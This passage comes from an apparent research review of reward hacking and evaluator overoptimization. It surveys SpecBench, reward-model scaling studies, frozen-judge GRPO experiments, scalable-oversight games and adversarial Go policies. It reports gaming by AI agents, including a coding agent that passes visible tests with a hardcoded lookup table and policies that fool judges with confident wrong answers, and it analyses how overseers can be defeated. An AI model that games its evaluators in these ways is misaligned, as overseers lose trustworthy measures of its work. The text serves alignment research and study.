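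Coding agents show the opposite trend. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time, and revised its program to pass the tests. Hidden tests then checked those features in combination. The visible tests serve as the evaluator and the hidden tests as the gold standard, so the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate measures overrating. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models, as ranked by the general knowledge exam MMLU, passed more of the hidden tests, so the visible tests overrated them less.

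One agent produced the kind of exploit the argument predicts. Asked to write a C compiler, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

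Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. A weak agent can produce such a program because it can't write a better one. The results therefore reflect inability as well as exploitation, and some of the advantage of stronger models is better programming. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train the agents on the tests, so the experiment doesn't show what long reinforcement learning would do to a strong model.

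The two sets of results are compatible because the effect of capability depends on whether the highest-scoring output is also a good one. In *SpecBench* it is, since a reference program for each task passes every visible and hidden test. A better programmer comes closer to that program and has less need of shortcuts. In the motorway task, the formula gives its highest score to a car that stays on the ramp, so a better optimizer moves away from what the designer wants.

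*SpecBench* also varied the evaluator, by adding visible tests that combine features. Overrating fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues think that richer tests help when an agent can do the work but had no signal to do it, and that they can increase overrating when the work is too hard for the agent.

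### Larger reward models and larger policies

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* varied both the agent and the evaluator, using learned evaluators. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human as the gold standard. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its labels. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters then optimized against each of these frozen evaluators.

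Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial gain and β determines how quickly further optimization erodes it. The score peaks at d = α/2β, with a value of α²/4β. If α is 1, for example, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the peak from d = 2.5 to d = 5 and raises it from 1.25 to 2.5. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so a larger evaluator could withstand more optimization and led to better answers at the peak. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β log d), in which a single value of α fitted every reward model and β again fell with size.

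This comparison alone could support either account, because a larger reward model is both a better evaluator and less far behind the policy. But the study also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, using a reward model with 12 million parameters for both. The difference between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both policies, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization.

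Overoptimization didn't increase when the policy grew from 100 to 500 times the size of the evaluator. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. In that case the smaller policy had less than half as many parameters as the evaluator and the larger one had twice as many, so making the agent larger than the evaluator had no visible effect. These results suggest that the coefficient a is close to zero and that b is not.

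*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that it could have missed a trend because it tested only two policy sizes. The larger policy had only five times the parameters of the smaller one, whereas the largest reward model had a thousand times the parameters of the smallest. The extra parameters also may not have made the policy much better at finding the evaluator's errors, since the larger policy moved no further from its starting point in the same number of training steps.

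A larger evaluator may be more robust only because it is more accurate. In the same experiments, reward models of a fixed size were more robust to optimization when trained on more comparisons. The study found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, even if one achieves this through size and the other through data. If so, more ratings from a person could partly make up for using a smaller network to model that person.

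In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues used much larger models and also found that large policies gain less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, reinforcement learning raised average performance on reasoning tasks by 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and by 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter policy. The smaller gain is consistent with the gap account, since the largest policy was far larger than its evaluator, but a strong policy also has less left to learn from any evaluator. Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate reward models may limit the gains, but they didn't measure how much each reward model overrated each policy, so we can't tell from the smaller gains whether exploitation increased.

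### A crossed experiment with frozen judges

Wang designed an experiment to separate the two accounts. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61%, respectively, of 200 held-out problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each policy then trained against four frozen LLM judges. Three were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the fourth was a Llama model with 3 billion. Later stages added three more judges for the smaller policy and one for the larger, for a total of 12 policy-judge combinations and 42 runs.

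A judge sees the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and says yes or no to whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the judge's calibrated probability of saying yes. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples eight solutions to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Training uses no KL penalty and lasts 150 to 250 steps.

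For each combination, Wang set a threshold before training at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. A wrong answer that scores above the threshold is a false positive. If FPR is the current false-positive rate and FPR₀ the rate at the start, the fooled fraction is

h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀)

The measure h is 0 if training has left the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers unchanged and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and about 86% later, so h rose to about 0.8. The *onset* of hacking is the step at which h reaches a chosen level, 0.3 or 0.5, and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The *depth* is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

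The table shows the results for the eight combinations in which both policies faced the same judges. Average overrating, in the last two columns, is the share of the 200 held-out answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Onset (h = 0.3), steps | Depth | Overrating at start | Overrating at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
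| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.29 | 17 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.75 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.87 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
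| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.39 | 34 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Before running the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang chose two pairs of policy-judge combinations to compare. In one pair, the 3B judge scored the 0.5B policy and the 7B judge scored the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge was further ahead of its policy by both measures. It had 6.3 times as many parameters as its policy and a lead of 2.40, compared with 4.9 times and 1.49 for the 7B judge. The gap account therefore predicts that hacking will start later, or at least no earlier, against the 3B judge. Instead, h reached 0.5 after about 26 steps against the 3B judge and about 90 against the 7B judge, and the depth was 0.82 compared with 0.41.

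In the other pair, the 0.5B policy faced the 1.5B judge and the 1.5B policy faced the 3B judge. The 1.5B judge again had the larger lead over its policy (1.76 against 0.99), but hacking again came sooner (after 19 steps rather than 37) and went deeper. Both pairs contradict the gap account and agree with the evaluator account, since the judge with the lower AUC did worse each time.

The 7B judge's depth was below 0.5, so some runs reached the chosen level of 0.5 late or never, which exaggerates the delay. At a level of 0.3, which Wang added later, the first pair still differs by a factor of 2.6. Measuring progress by KL divergence instead of training steps does not change the order either.

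Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less deeply. Across all 12 combinations, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), but only −0.30 with the judge's lead (−0.80 to 0.34). For onset, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

#### Comparing the policies under one judge

Changing the policy while keeping the same judge had no consistent effect on the onset or depth of hacking. With the 3B Qwen judge, hacking started later for the larger policy. With the 7B judge, it started sooner for the larger policy at the 0.5 level, but the difference almost disappeared at 0.3, and Wang does not treat it as a real effect.

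Average overrating, which gives a clearer comparison, was lower for the larger policy under all four judges, both at the start and at step 150. This contradicts the general claim that the part of the score due to overrating grows as the agent becomes more capable relative to its evaluator. The larger policy gave fewer wrong answers, so there were fewer for the judge to overrate. Each combination of policy and judge had its own acceptance threshold, so the comparison is not exact, but a slight change in threshold would not easily explain differences as large as those at step 150 under the three weaker judges.

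One detail in Wang's data favours premise 4. Before training, all four judges accepted a larger share of the larger policy's wrong answers than of the smaller policy's. For the 3B Qwen judge, the shares were 35.9% and 26.5%. The premise may be right that the larger policy makes subtler mistakes, or the larger policy may fail mainly on harder problems, which the judge can't solve either. In both cases, the judge's AUC depends partly on the agent whose answers it scores, so an evaluator's quality is not entirely separate from the agent's ability.

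#### What the policies learned

Training against the judges raised acceptance but not accuracy. Average accuracy on the held-out problems never rose by more than 3.7 percentage points in any combination, and it fell against the weaker judges. Under the 1.5B judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to practically all. These runs therefore don't show the usual course of overoptimization, in which the gold-standard score rises before it falls.

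Most of the exploits were fluent solutions with an error. One problem was to find the total number of pictures drawn by three people. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82. An agent could produce this answer without understanding the judge. Training had reinforced confident solutions whether or not they were right.

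A control experiment replaced the judge with the correct answers. After 150 steps, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy had risen by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The same recipe could improve this policy, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their scores. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat accuracy may just mean that the training was too short or the model too small.

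Accuracy on the solutions sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang checked four of these after 50 steps and found that the policies had mostly become more consistent in giving the answer that was already most likely, instead of sometimes sampling another by chance. When they had to give the most likely answer, their accuracy had hardly changed, so the rise in these four is weak evidence that the judges taught them anything.

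#### How far the result reaches

Wang doesn't claim to have separated the two accounts statistically. The judge's lead is its AUC minus a number that depends only on the policy, so the two measures are closely related, and there were only two policies. The interval for the difference between the two measures' correlations with depth runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The combinations also share judges and policies, which makes all the intervals narrower than they should be. An attempt to predict the depth for three new judges before training was inconclusive, because AUC put them in the right order but a random guess would do that one time in six.

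The more serious limit is that the experiments barely tested the case the objection is about, an agent more capable than its evaluator. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the other, the 1.5B policy was paired with a 0.6B Qwen3 judge, but the two were about equally skilled, with the judge solving 58.5% of the problems and the policy 61%. Hacking started after 18 steps with this judge, compared with 17 for the 1.5B judge, and the depth was 0.98 compared with 0.97. These results show no sign of a gap effect, but the depth could hardly have gone higher, and the two judges came from different model families.

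An effect could still appear once the agent is clearly more capable than the judge. Pan and colleagues saw abrupt changes as their networks grew, which is a reason not to extrapolate from two small policies. The experiment also covers a single task, with judges that reply in one word and don't reason first, and the pairs that contradict the gap account have only two to four runs per combination. According to the paper, Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

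The evaluator's size alone did not reliably predict how easily it was fooled. The larger judge in each model family was fooled less deeply, but among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters tested with the smaller policy, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. Some exploits were also specific to one judge. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely fooled the 3B Llama judge, though those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges sometimes did.

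Two other results are consistent with Wang's comparison of judges. Wang describes an unpublished 2025 manuscript by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which varied both policy and evaluator among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a creative writing task. The evaluator's size mattered most, even when the evaluator was already far larger than the policy, which is hard to explain if only the gap matters. ICLR 2026 did not accept the manuscript, so the result deserves less weight than its design would suggest. Wang also notes that weakening a frozen judge sped up hacking in recent debate experiments, though this lowers the judge's quality and widens the gap at the same time.

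### Which flaw an agent finds

An evaluator can have a serious flaw that an agent never exploits, because training can only reinforce what the agent sometimes produces. To measure this, Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each kind, they measured how often the agent produced it and how often the evaluator accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers in a training step to get the *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

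If 4% of a policy's answers are a lone brace and the judge accepts 63% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5. If the policy produces a lone brace a hundred times less often, the exposure falls to about 0.065, even though the judge still accepts 63% of them.

The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on mathematics problems against seven judges. Unlike Wang's judges, these compared each answer with the correct one. Without intervention, the policy almost never produced empty answers. In one 300-step run against a judge known to be vulnerable, it produced 5 in 76,800 samples, or one every 60 steps, and no exploit developed. In other runs, an exploit took hold only after the judge had rewarded it at least 234 times. At one empty answer every 60 steps, the policy would need about 14,000 steps to earn that many rewards, even if the judge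 accepted every one.

The policy could exploit a flaw that it came across often enough. Lyu and colleagues altered one judge to accept every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. The policy exploited that judge from step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. To study real flaws, they replaced about a quarter of the policy's earlier training examples with 14 kinds of empty answers. Each kind made up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples, and its share was set independently of how readily the judges accepted it. An exploit then took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to appear was the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6.

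A smaller test shows why predicting exploits requires knowing both how often the policy produces an output and how often the judge accepts it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and the lone brace on 69%. The policy produced the brace several times more often and exploited it first. But how often the policy produces an output predicts only which exploit comes first. In three of four runs of this type, the exploit that the judge accepted more readily appeared later and had replaced the first by step 300. Longer training can therefore move a policy from the exploit it finds most easily to one that earns more reward.

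A judge's accuracy on normal answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned for checking answers, was right on 97.9% of the policy's normal answers, and the model it was made from was right on 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one. This seems to conflict with Wang's correlation between AUC and depth, but Wang's policies exploited judges with ordinary wrong solutions, which are also what the AUC measures. A lone brace is so rare among normal answers that a judge can assess those almost perfectly and still accept the brace. An evaluator's quality therefore has to be measured on the outputs that optimization will produce, which is difficult to do in advance.

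Exploits appeared only on problems that the policy rarely solved. On these hard problems, an accepted empty answer is often one of the few rewarded answers in its group of eight, so GRPO reinforces it more strongly than on easy problems, where most of the group earns a reward anyway. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit counts about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

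This suggests that capability has two opposite effects. A more capable agent finds more of the problems easy, so it has less incentive to use exploits. But it may also produce kinds of answers that a weaker agent never would, including some that the evaluator overrates. Only an experiment that varies the policy could compare these effects, and this one used a single policy with exploits that the experimenters had taught it.

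### Simulated people

None of these experiments trains agents against an explicit simulation of a person's judgment while varying the capability gap. Pan and colleagues simulated drivers who accelerate when the road is clear and brake when they get too close to the car ahead, and their other tasks included a diabetic patient and a population during an epidemic. But these people were part of the environment, and a formula computed the reward. An agent could affect the drivers by blocking the ramp, but its reward did not depend on their approval.

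*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provides the closest substitute. In its experiments, a 6-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the person, and smaller reward models serve as imperfect copies of it. Varying the smaller models shows how the fidelity of a human model affects the damage from optimization. But the 6-billion-parameter model also supplies the gold standard, so the simulated person is right by definition. Human error, H − W, is therefore zero, and all the overrating is prediction error, E − H. The paper lists mistakes by real labellers as a further source of overoptimization that its setup excludes.

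An experiment that includes both kinds of error would need a person's ratings, an independent measure of true worth, and at least two models of that person with different accuracy. In the pier example, one evaluator could learn from 500 of the engineer's ratings and another from 50,000. Agents of different ability would then train against each evaluator, and the engineer and a specialist in marine structures would separately mark samples of the winning plans. If the better evaluator reduced only the difference between its scores and the engineer's marks, a stronger agent could still exploit gaps in the engineer's knowledge.

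## Making the human model stronger along with the agent

The obvious reply to the argument is that designers can upgrade the human model whenever they upgrade the agent, so that the capability gap never opens. A human model is itself a machine-learning system, so the advances that produce more capable agents, such as larger networks and more computation, should also produce better predictions of human judgment. The reply has merit even if the gap does not cause exploits. Wang's experiment with frozen judges suggested that the evaluator's own quality matters more than its lead over the agent, and an upgrade improves that quality.

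How well the reply works depends on how fast the evaluator must improve, whether the agent or the evaluator gains more from added capability, whether a more capable evaluator is also harder to exploit, and where its extra accuracy would come from.

### How fast the evaluator has to improve

In the selection model, where s is the typical size of the evaluator's error relative to the spread in true worth, an evaluator with s = 1 overrates the winner by an average of 1.09 points at N = 10 and 2.29 points at N = 1,000. To hold overrating at 1.09 while N rises to 1,000, s has to satisfy

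3.24s²/√(1 + s²) = 1.09

which gives s ≈ 0.63. A hundred times as much search therefore requires the typical error to shrink by a little over a third. Put another way, the correlation between score and true worth has to rise from 0.71 to 0.85. Going on to a million outputs lowers the required s only to 0.50. The demand is weaker still if the agent's outputs also become more varied in true worth, as a more capable agent's might. If that spread doubles, an s of 0.85 is enough at N = 1,000.

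An evaluator could plausibly improve at this rate. If the variance of its error were inversely proportional to the number of human ratings it learned from, as when averaging independent noise, about two and a half times as many ratings would reduce s from 1 to 0.63. But extra ratings reduce only the error in predicting the human. Suppose half of the original variance is the human's own error, independent of the rest. Even an evaluator that predicted the human perfectly would then have an s of 0.71, and best-of-1,000 would overrate its winner by 1.32 points, so more ratings from the same person could not bring the overrating down to 1.09.

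Heavy-tailed errors make the task much harder. The evaluator described earlier is exactly right except on one output in a thousand, which it overrates by 20 points. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.63, which was good enough in the normal case. But it overrates the winner of best-of-1,000 by an average of 12.6 points, because a thousand draws will probably include at least one of the mistakes. At N = 10 the average is only 0.2 points. To keep the average at 0.2 as N rises from 10 to 1,000, the mistakes have to become a hundred times rarer.

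An improvement in the evaluator's accuracy from 99.9% to 99.999% would be hard to confirm. An experimenter would have to check about 300,000 random outputs without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 100,000. An evaluator can therefore keep up with the agent by every ordinary measure of accuracy and still fall behind in the rare cases that a longer search will find.

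### Which side gains more from added capability

An agent and an evaluator of equal general ability may still differ in skill at the contest between them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how skill on each side grows with general ability. They had language models play games in which one model, the overseer, tries to catch or resist another that is trying to defeat oversight. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. For each game, they gave each model one Elo rating as overseer and another as the overseer's opponent.

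Elo ratings translate directly into chances of winning. If the overseer's rating in the game is D points below its opponent's, then

overseer's chance of winning = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. With a 400-point deficit it is 1/11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues model the relationship between general ability and skill in a game as a line with three segments. Below some threshold of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that threshold, skill rises linearly with general ability. Beyond a second threshold, further ability brings no benefit, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The slope of the middle segment is how many points of skill a model gains per point of general ability, and it can differ between the two sides of the same game.

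This difference decides whether joint upgrades work. If both sides gain u points of general ability, the overseer's deficit in the game grows by

(agent's slope − overseer's slope) × u

Suppose an overseer and an agent have the same general ability and each wins half the time. Both then gain 400 points of general ability. If the agent's slope is 1 and the overseer's is 0.5, the agent gains 400 points of skill at the game and the overseer gains only 200, so the overseer now wins 24% of the time. If the slopes are reversed, the overseer wins 76% of the time. An overseer that keeps up with the agent in general ability may therefore still fall behind at the game.

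Two of the games give the reply some support. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent through discussion and votes. Both sides improved roughly linearly with general ability, and the villagers, who act as overseers, improved faster. In Debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who is the overseer. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. On one of the other three question sets, neither side improved much.

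However, the slopes varied considerably between games and did not always favour the overseer. Engels and colleagues also expected the debaters' line to be flat, because each side in a debate has an opponent working against it. When an evaluator model scores a single agent's plan, no second agent points out the plan's faults. Anyone relying on joint upgrades would have to measure both slopes on the actual work the evaluator scores, which requires a gold standard.

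### Nested oversight

When an agent is far more capable than any trusted overseer, designers could close the gap in stages. In *nested oversight*, a version of the bootstrapping scheme that Arbital described, each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted. Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that this succeeds by dividing the total difference in general ability into n equal steps and multiplying the overseer's chances of winning at each step, since a failure at any step defeats the whole process.

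More steps make each contest easier but add chances to fail. The table shows the result for a total difference of 400 general points when both slopes are 1. The middle column assumes a game in which an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched, and the last column assumes one that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal ability.

| Steps | Success, evenly matched | Success, overseer favoured by 400 points |
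|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Splitting the capability gap into smaller, nested steps helps only when the game already favours the overseer. It can then extend the overseer's advantage to a stronger opponent, though too many steps undo the benefit. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the slopes are equal and the overseer has no advantage at equal ability.

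They used their measured slopes and the best number of steps for each game to estimate the chance of success when the final model is 400 general points above the first overseer. It was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, and 10.0% and 9.4% for the other two games. The Debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. All four rates fall further as the final model becomes stronger.

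These figures are calculated from fitted lines because the models played only single steps. The general ratings of the models in the study spanned 274 points, so a 400-point difference lies outside the range of the data. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that real errors could compound or cancel from one step to the next. The opponents were models prompted to work against the overseer, so the rates apply to deliberate deception, not to exploits found by chance during training.

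With nesting, only the first overseer could be a model of a human. Each later overseer is an AI system whose judgment counts because an earlier overseer approved it. A mistake by the human model at the first step would pass to every later overseer, and their victories would not reveal it.

### Go programs that lost to weaker players

The reply assumes that a more capable evaluator is harder to exploit. Go is a severe test of this assumption because the best programs are far stronger than any human and every legal move is open to both sides. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo stayed frozen while each adversary trained against it. The adversaries could query KataGo's network for its output in any position but couldn't read its parameters.

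Training their first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, choosing moves directly from its network without looking ahead. The adversary did not play well, but it lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that prevented this mistake and trained a second adversary against the repaired version.

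The second adversary exploits a different weakness. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, a threat KataGo does not detect until it is too late. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing with enough search to be superhuman, yet it loses to amateurs. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

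KataGo was vastly more capable in ordinary play than the program that beat it. A large lead in capability therefore does not guarantee that an evaluator resists exploitation, which counts against the idea that an agent must be more capable than its evaluator to exploit it. The adversary won because it had trained enough to find one blind spot in KataGo's play.

The Go program KataGo lost to the adversary less often when it had more time to think, but it still lost most games. The adversary's win rate fell from about 97% when KataGo examined roughly 4,000 positions per move to 72% when it examined 10 million. An evaluator model that reasons for longer before giving a score might likewise become harder to fool but still not be safe.

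The comparison between KataGo and an evaluator has limits. An adversary that plays weak Go can't beat KataGo without an exploit, so its training could reward only exploits, whereas an agent trained on an evaluator's score can often raise it by doing good work. Wang and colleagues also deliberately used a great deal of computation to find a weakness. Ordinary training uses computation to raise the score, which can also become a search for weaknesses when real improvement is difficult.

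#### Attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to teach a superhuman program to defend against the ring attack, which is easy to explain to a beginner. The first added positions from known attacks to the program's training, as KataGo's developer had already begun to do. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which an adversary learned to beat the current program and the program then learned to beat that adversary. The third replaced the program's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the blind spot.

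Training on known attacks protected the programs against those attacks, but not against new adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained. When the defended programs examined 65,536 positions per move, the new adversaries won 56% of games against the program trained on known positions, 42% against the program that came out of the arms race, and 78% against the vision transformer. The first two programs are versions of KataGo and need far less search than that to be superhuman. The vision transformer is weaker, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 positions per move. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. Humans find these versions about equally easy to handle, but the programs had apparently learned to recognize particular rings rather than the general idea.

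In a new kind of attack, the adversary led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recovering. The adversary won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that searched 512 positions per move, but was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work, reports that a new ring attack against the same December 2023 version won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it examined 65,536. Another adversary won 81% of games against the final program of the arms race when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

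Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they conclude that a program trained on enough different attacks might become fully robust. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. In Go, the rules determine who won, so the program can learn the defence without human judgement. For a human model, someone must also establish the right score for each attack.

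Evidence from language models is less dramatic but agrees with the Go results. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) finds that larger models are not reliably more robust unless they are trained against attacks. It also finds that attackers gain when both sides double their computation, although this might reverse at larger scale.

Larger reward models withstood more optimization in the experiments described earlier, so greater capability helps an evaluator hold up under ordinary training. But a more capable evaluator can still have blind spots that an agent finds with modest effort.

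### Evaluators that go out of date

A larger human model predicts people better only if it has relevant data to learn from. Suppose the model of the engineer learned from ratings of conventional repair plans, and a new agent proposes a floating pier. A larger model may extrapolate more sensibly, since its general training has taught it more about engineering and how engineers think. But the old ratings don't cover floating piers, so nobody can check the extrapolation without asking the engineer.

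In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well judges trained on older models' answers score the answers of newer ones. They divided nine language models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. For each group of answers, they trained nine judges by combining three base models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, with three training methods.

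All nine judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The 24-billion-parameter judge had both the smallest and the largest loss, depending on the training method, so size did not reliably prevent the loss.

The outdated judges seem to lose accuracy mainly because strong models' answers are unfamiliar to them, rather than because strong models make subtler mistakes. Of the nine judges trained on strong models' answers, eight were more accurate on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers, so the strong answers were not harder to judge for an evaluator that had seen similar ones. New training data can fix the unfamiliarity. Judges trained on strong models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate at scoring them than the outdated judges were.

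New questions were a greater problem for the judges than new answers. Judges were almost always less accurate on questions they had not been trained on, by up to 10.2 points, and the 24-billion-parameter judge lost the most accuracy under each training method. This matters for the reply because people use a more capable agent for new tasks, not just for better answers to old ones.

Singh and colleagues also found a way to update a judge that takes fewer resources than training a new one. They took judges trained on weak models' answers and continued training them on strong models' answers. For two of the three base models, the updated judges did almost as well on strong models' answers as judges trained from scratch. Developers can therefore update an evaluator as agents improve, building on its earlier training.

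None of the nine models had trained against the judges, so the losses come from ordinary differences between weak and strong answers. An agent that optimizes a judge's score would move towards answers the judge wrongly scores highly, so the losses could be larger. The experiment also got its labels from mathematics problems with known solutions, whereas a human model needs a person's ratings. Once the agent's work exceeds that person's understanding, new ratings may be no more correct than old ones.

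### Retraining on the agent's own outputs

Designers can strengthen the evaluator by retraining it on outputs that expose its mistakes. They let the agent optimize against a frozen evaluator for a while, ask people to rate the resulting outputs, retrain the evaluator on those ratings, and start another round. Each new evaluator is therefore trained on the exploits that worked on the previous one. In language-model training, this procedure is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback.

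*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and was trained against reward models with 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and also served as the gold standard. In each round, it compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and a new reward model was trained on the comparisons.

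Overoptimization decreased from round to round. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive at the same distance, and the reward model's average score was closer to it. But the improvement slowed after about three rounds, and every version of the procedure still showed some overoptimization after four.

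Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of reward model scores and gold scores. Within each round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved further, even in later rounds when their averages were close. Outputs with unusually high scores influence training the most, so a mismatch there can do more harm than its effect on the average suggests.

#### The cost of each round

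The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. With 1,000 comparisons per round, the fourth reward model trains on 4,000, and the four models together process 10,000. Wolf and colleagues also tried methods that needed less computation, such as using only the latest comparisons, taking a sample of constant size, or averaging the reward models from different rounds. All of these improved on a single round, but with the smaller reward models, none did as well as training on all the comparisons. With the larger ones, some ways of combining reward models came close by the fourth round.

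The policy also had to start each round from the same base model. A policy that continued from the previous round kept the exploits it had learned. After it had overoptimized in the first two rounds, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward model had improved. Starting from a mixture of old and new policies helped on average but did not fix the worst cases. Restarting from the base model is reliable, but it discards any useful skills the policy learned in earlier rounds along with the exploits.

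These restarts make the experiment a favourable test of the reply. The reward model gained 1,000 comparisons each round, while the policy restarted with the same 410 million parameters and the same abilities, but the reply is about an agent that improves between rounds. A more capable agent could produce outputs unlike those in any earlier round, so the evaluator might have to learn to score unfamiliar outputs each time, and the improvement might level off sooner. Wolf and colleagues did not vary the size of the policy, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

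### Fresh ratings expose people to the agent again

Wolf and colleagues used a reward model in place of human raters, so their policy had nobody to influence. A real human model can learn about the agent's new outputs only if people look at them, which exposes those people to the influence that a frozen evaluator was meant to prevent.

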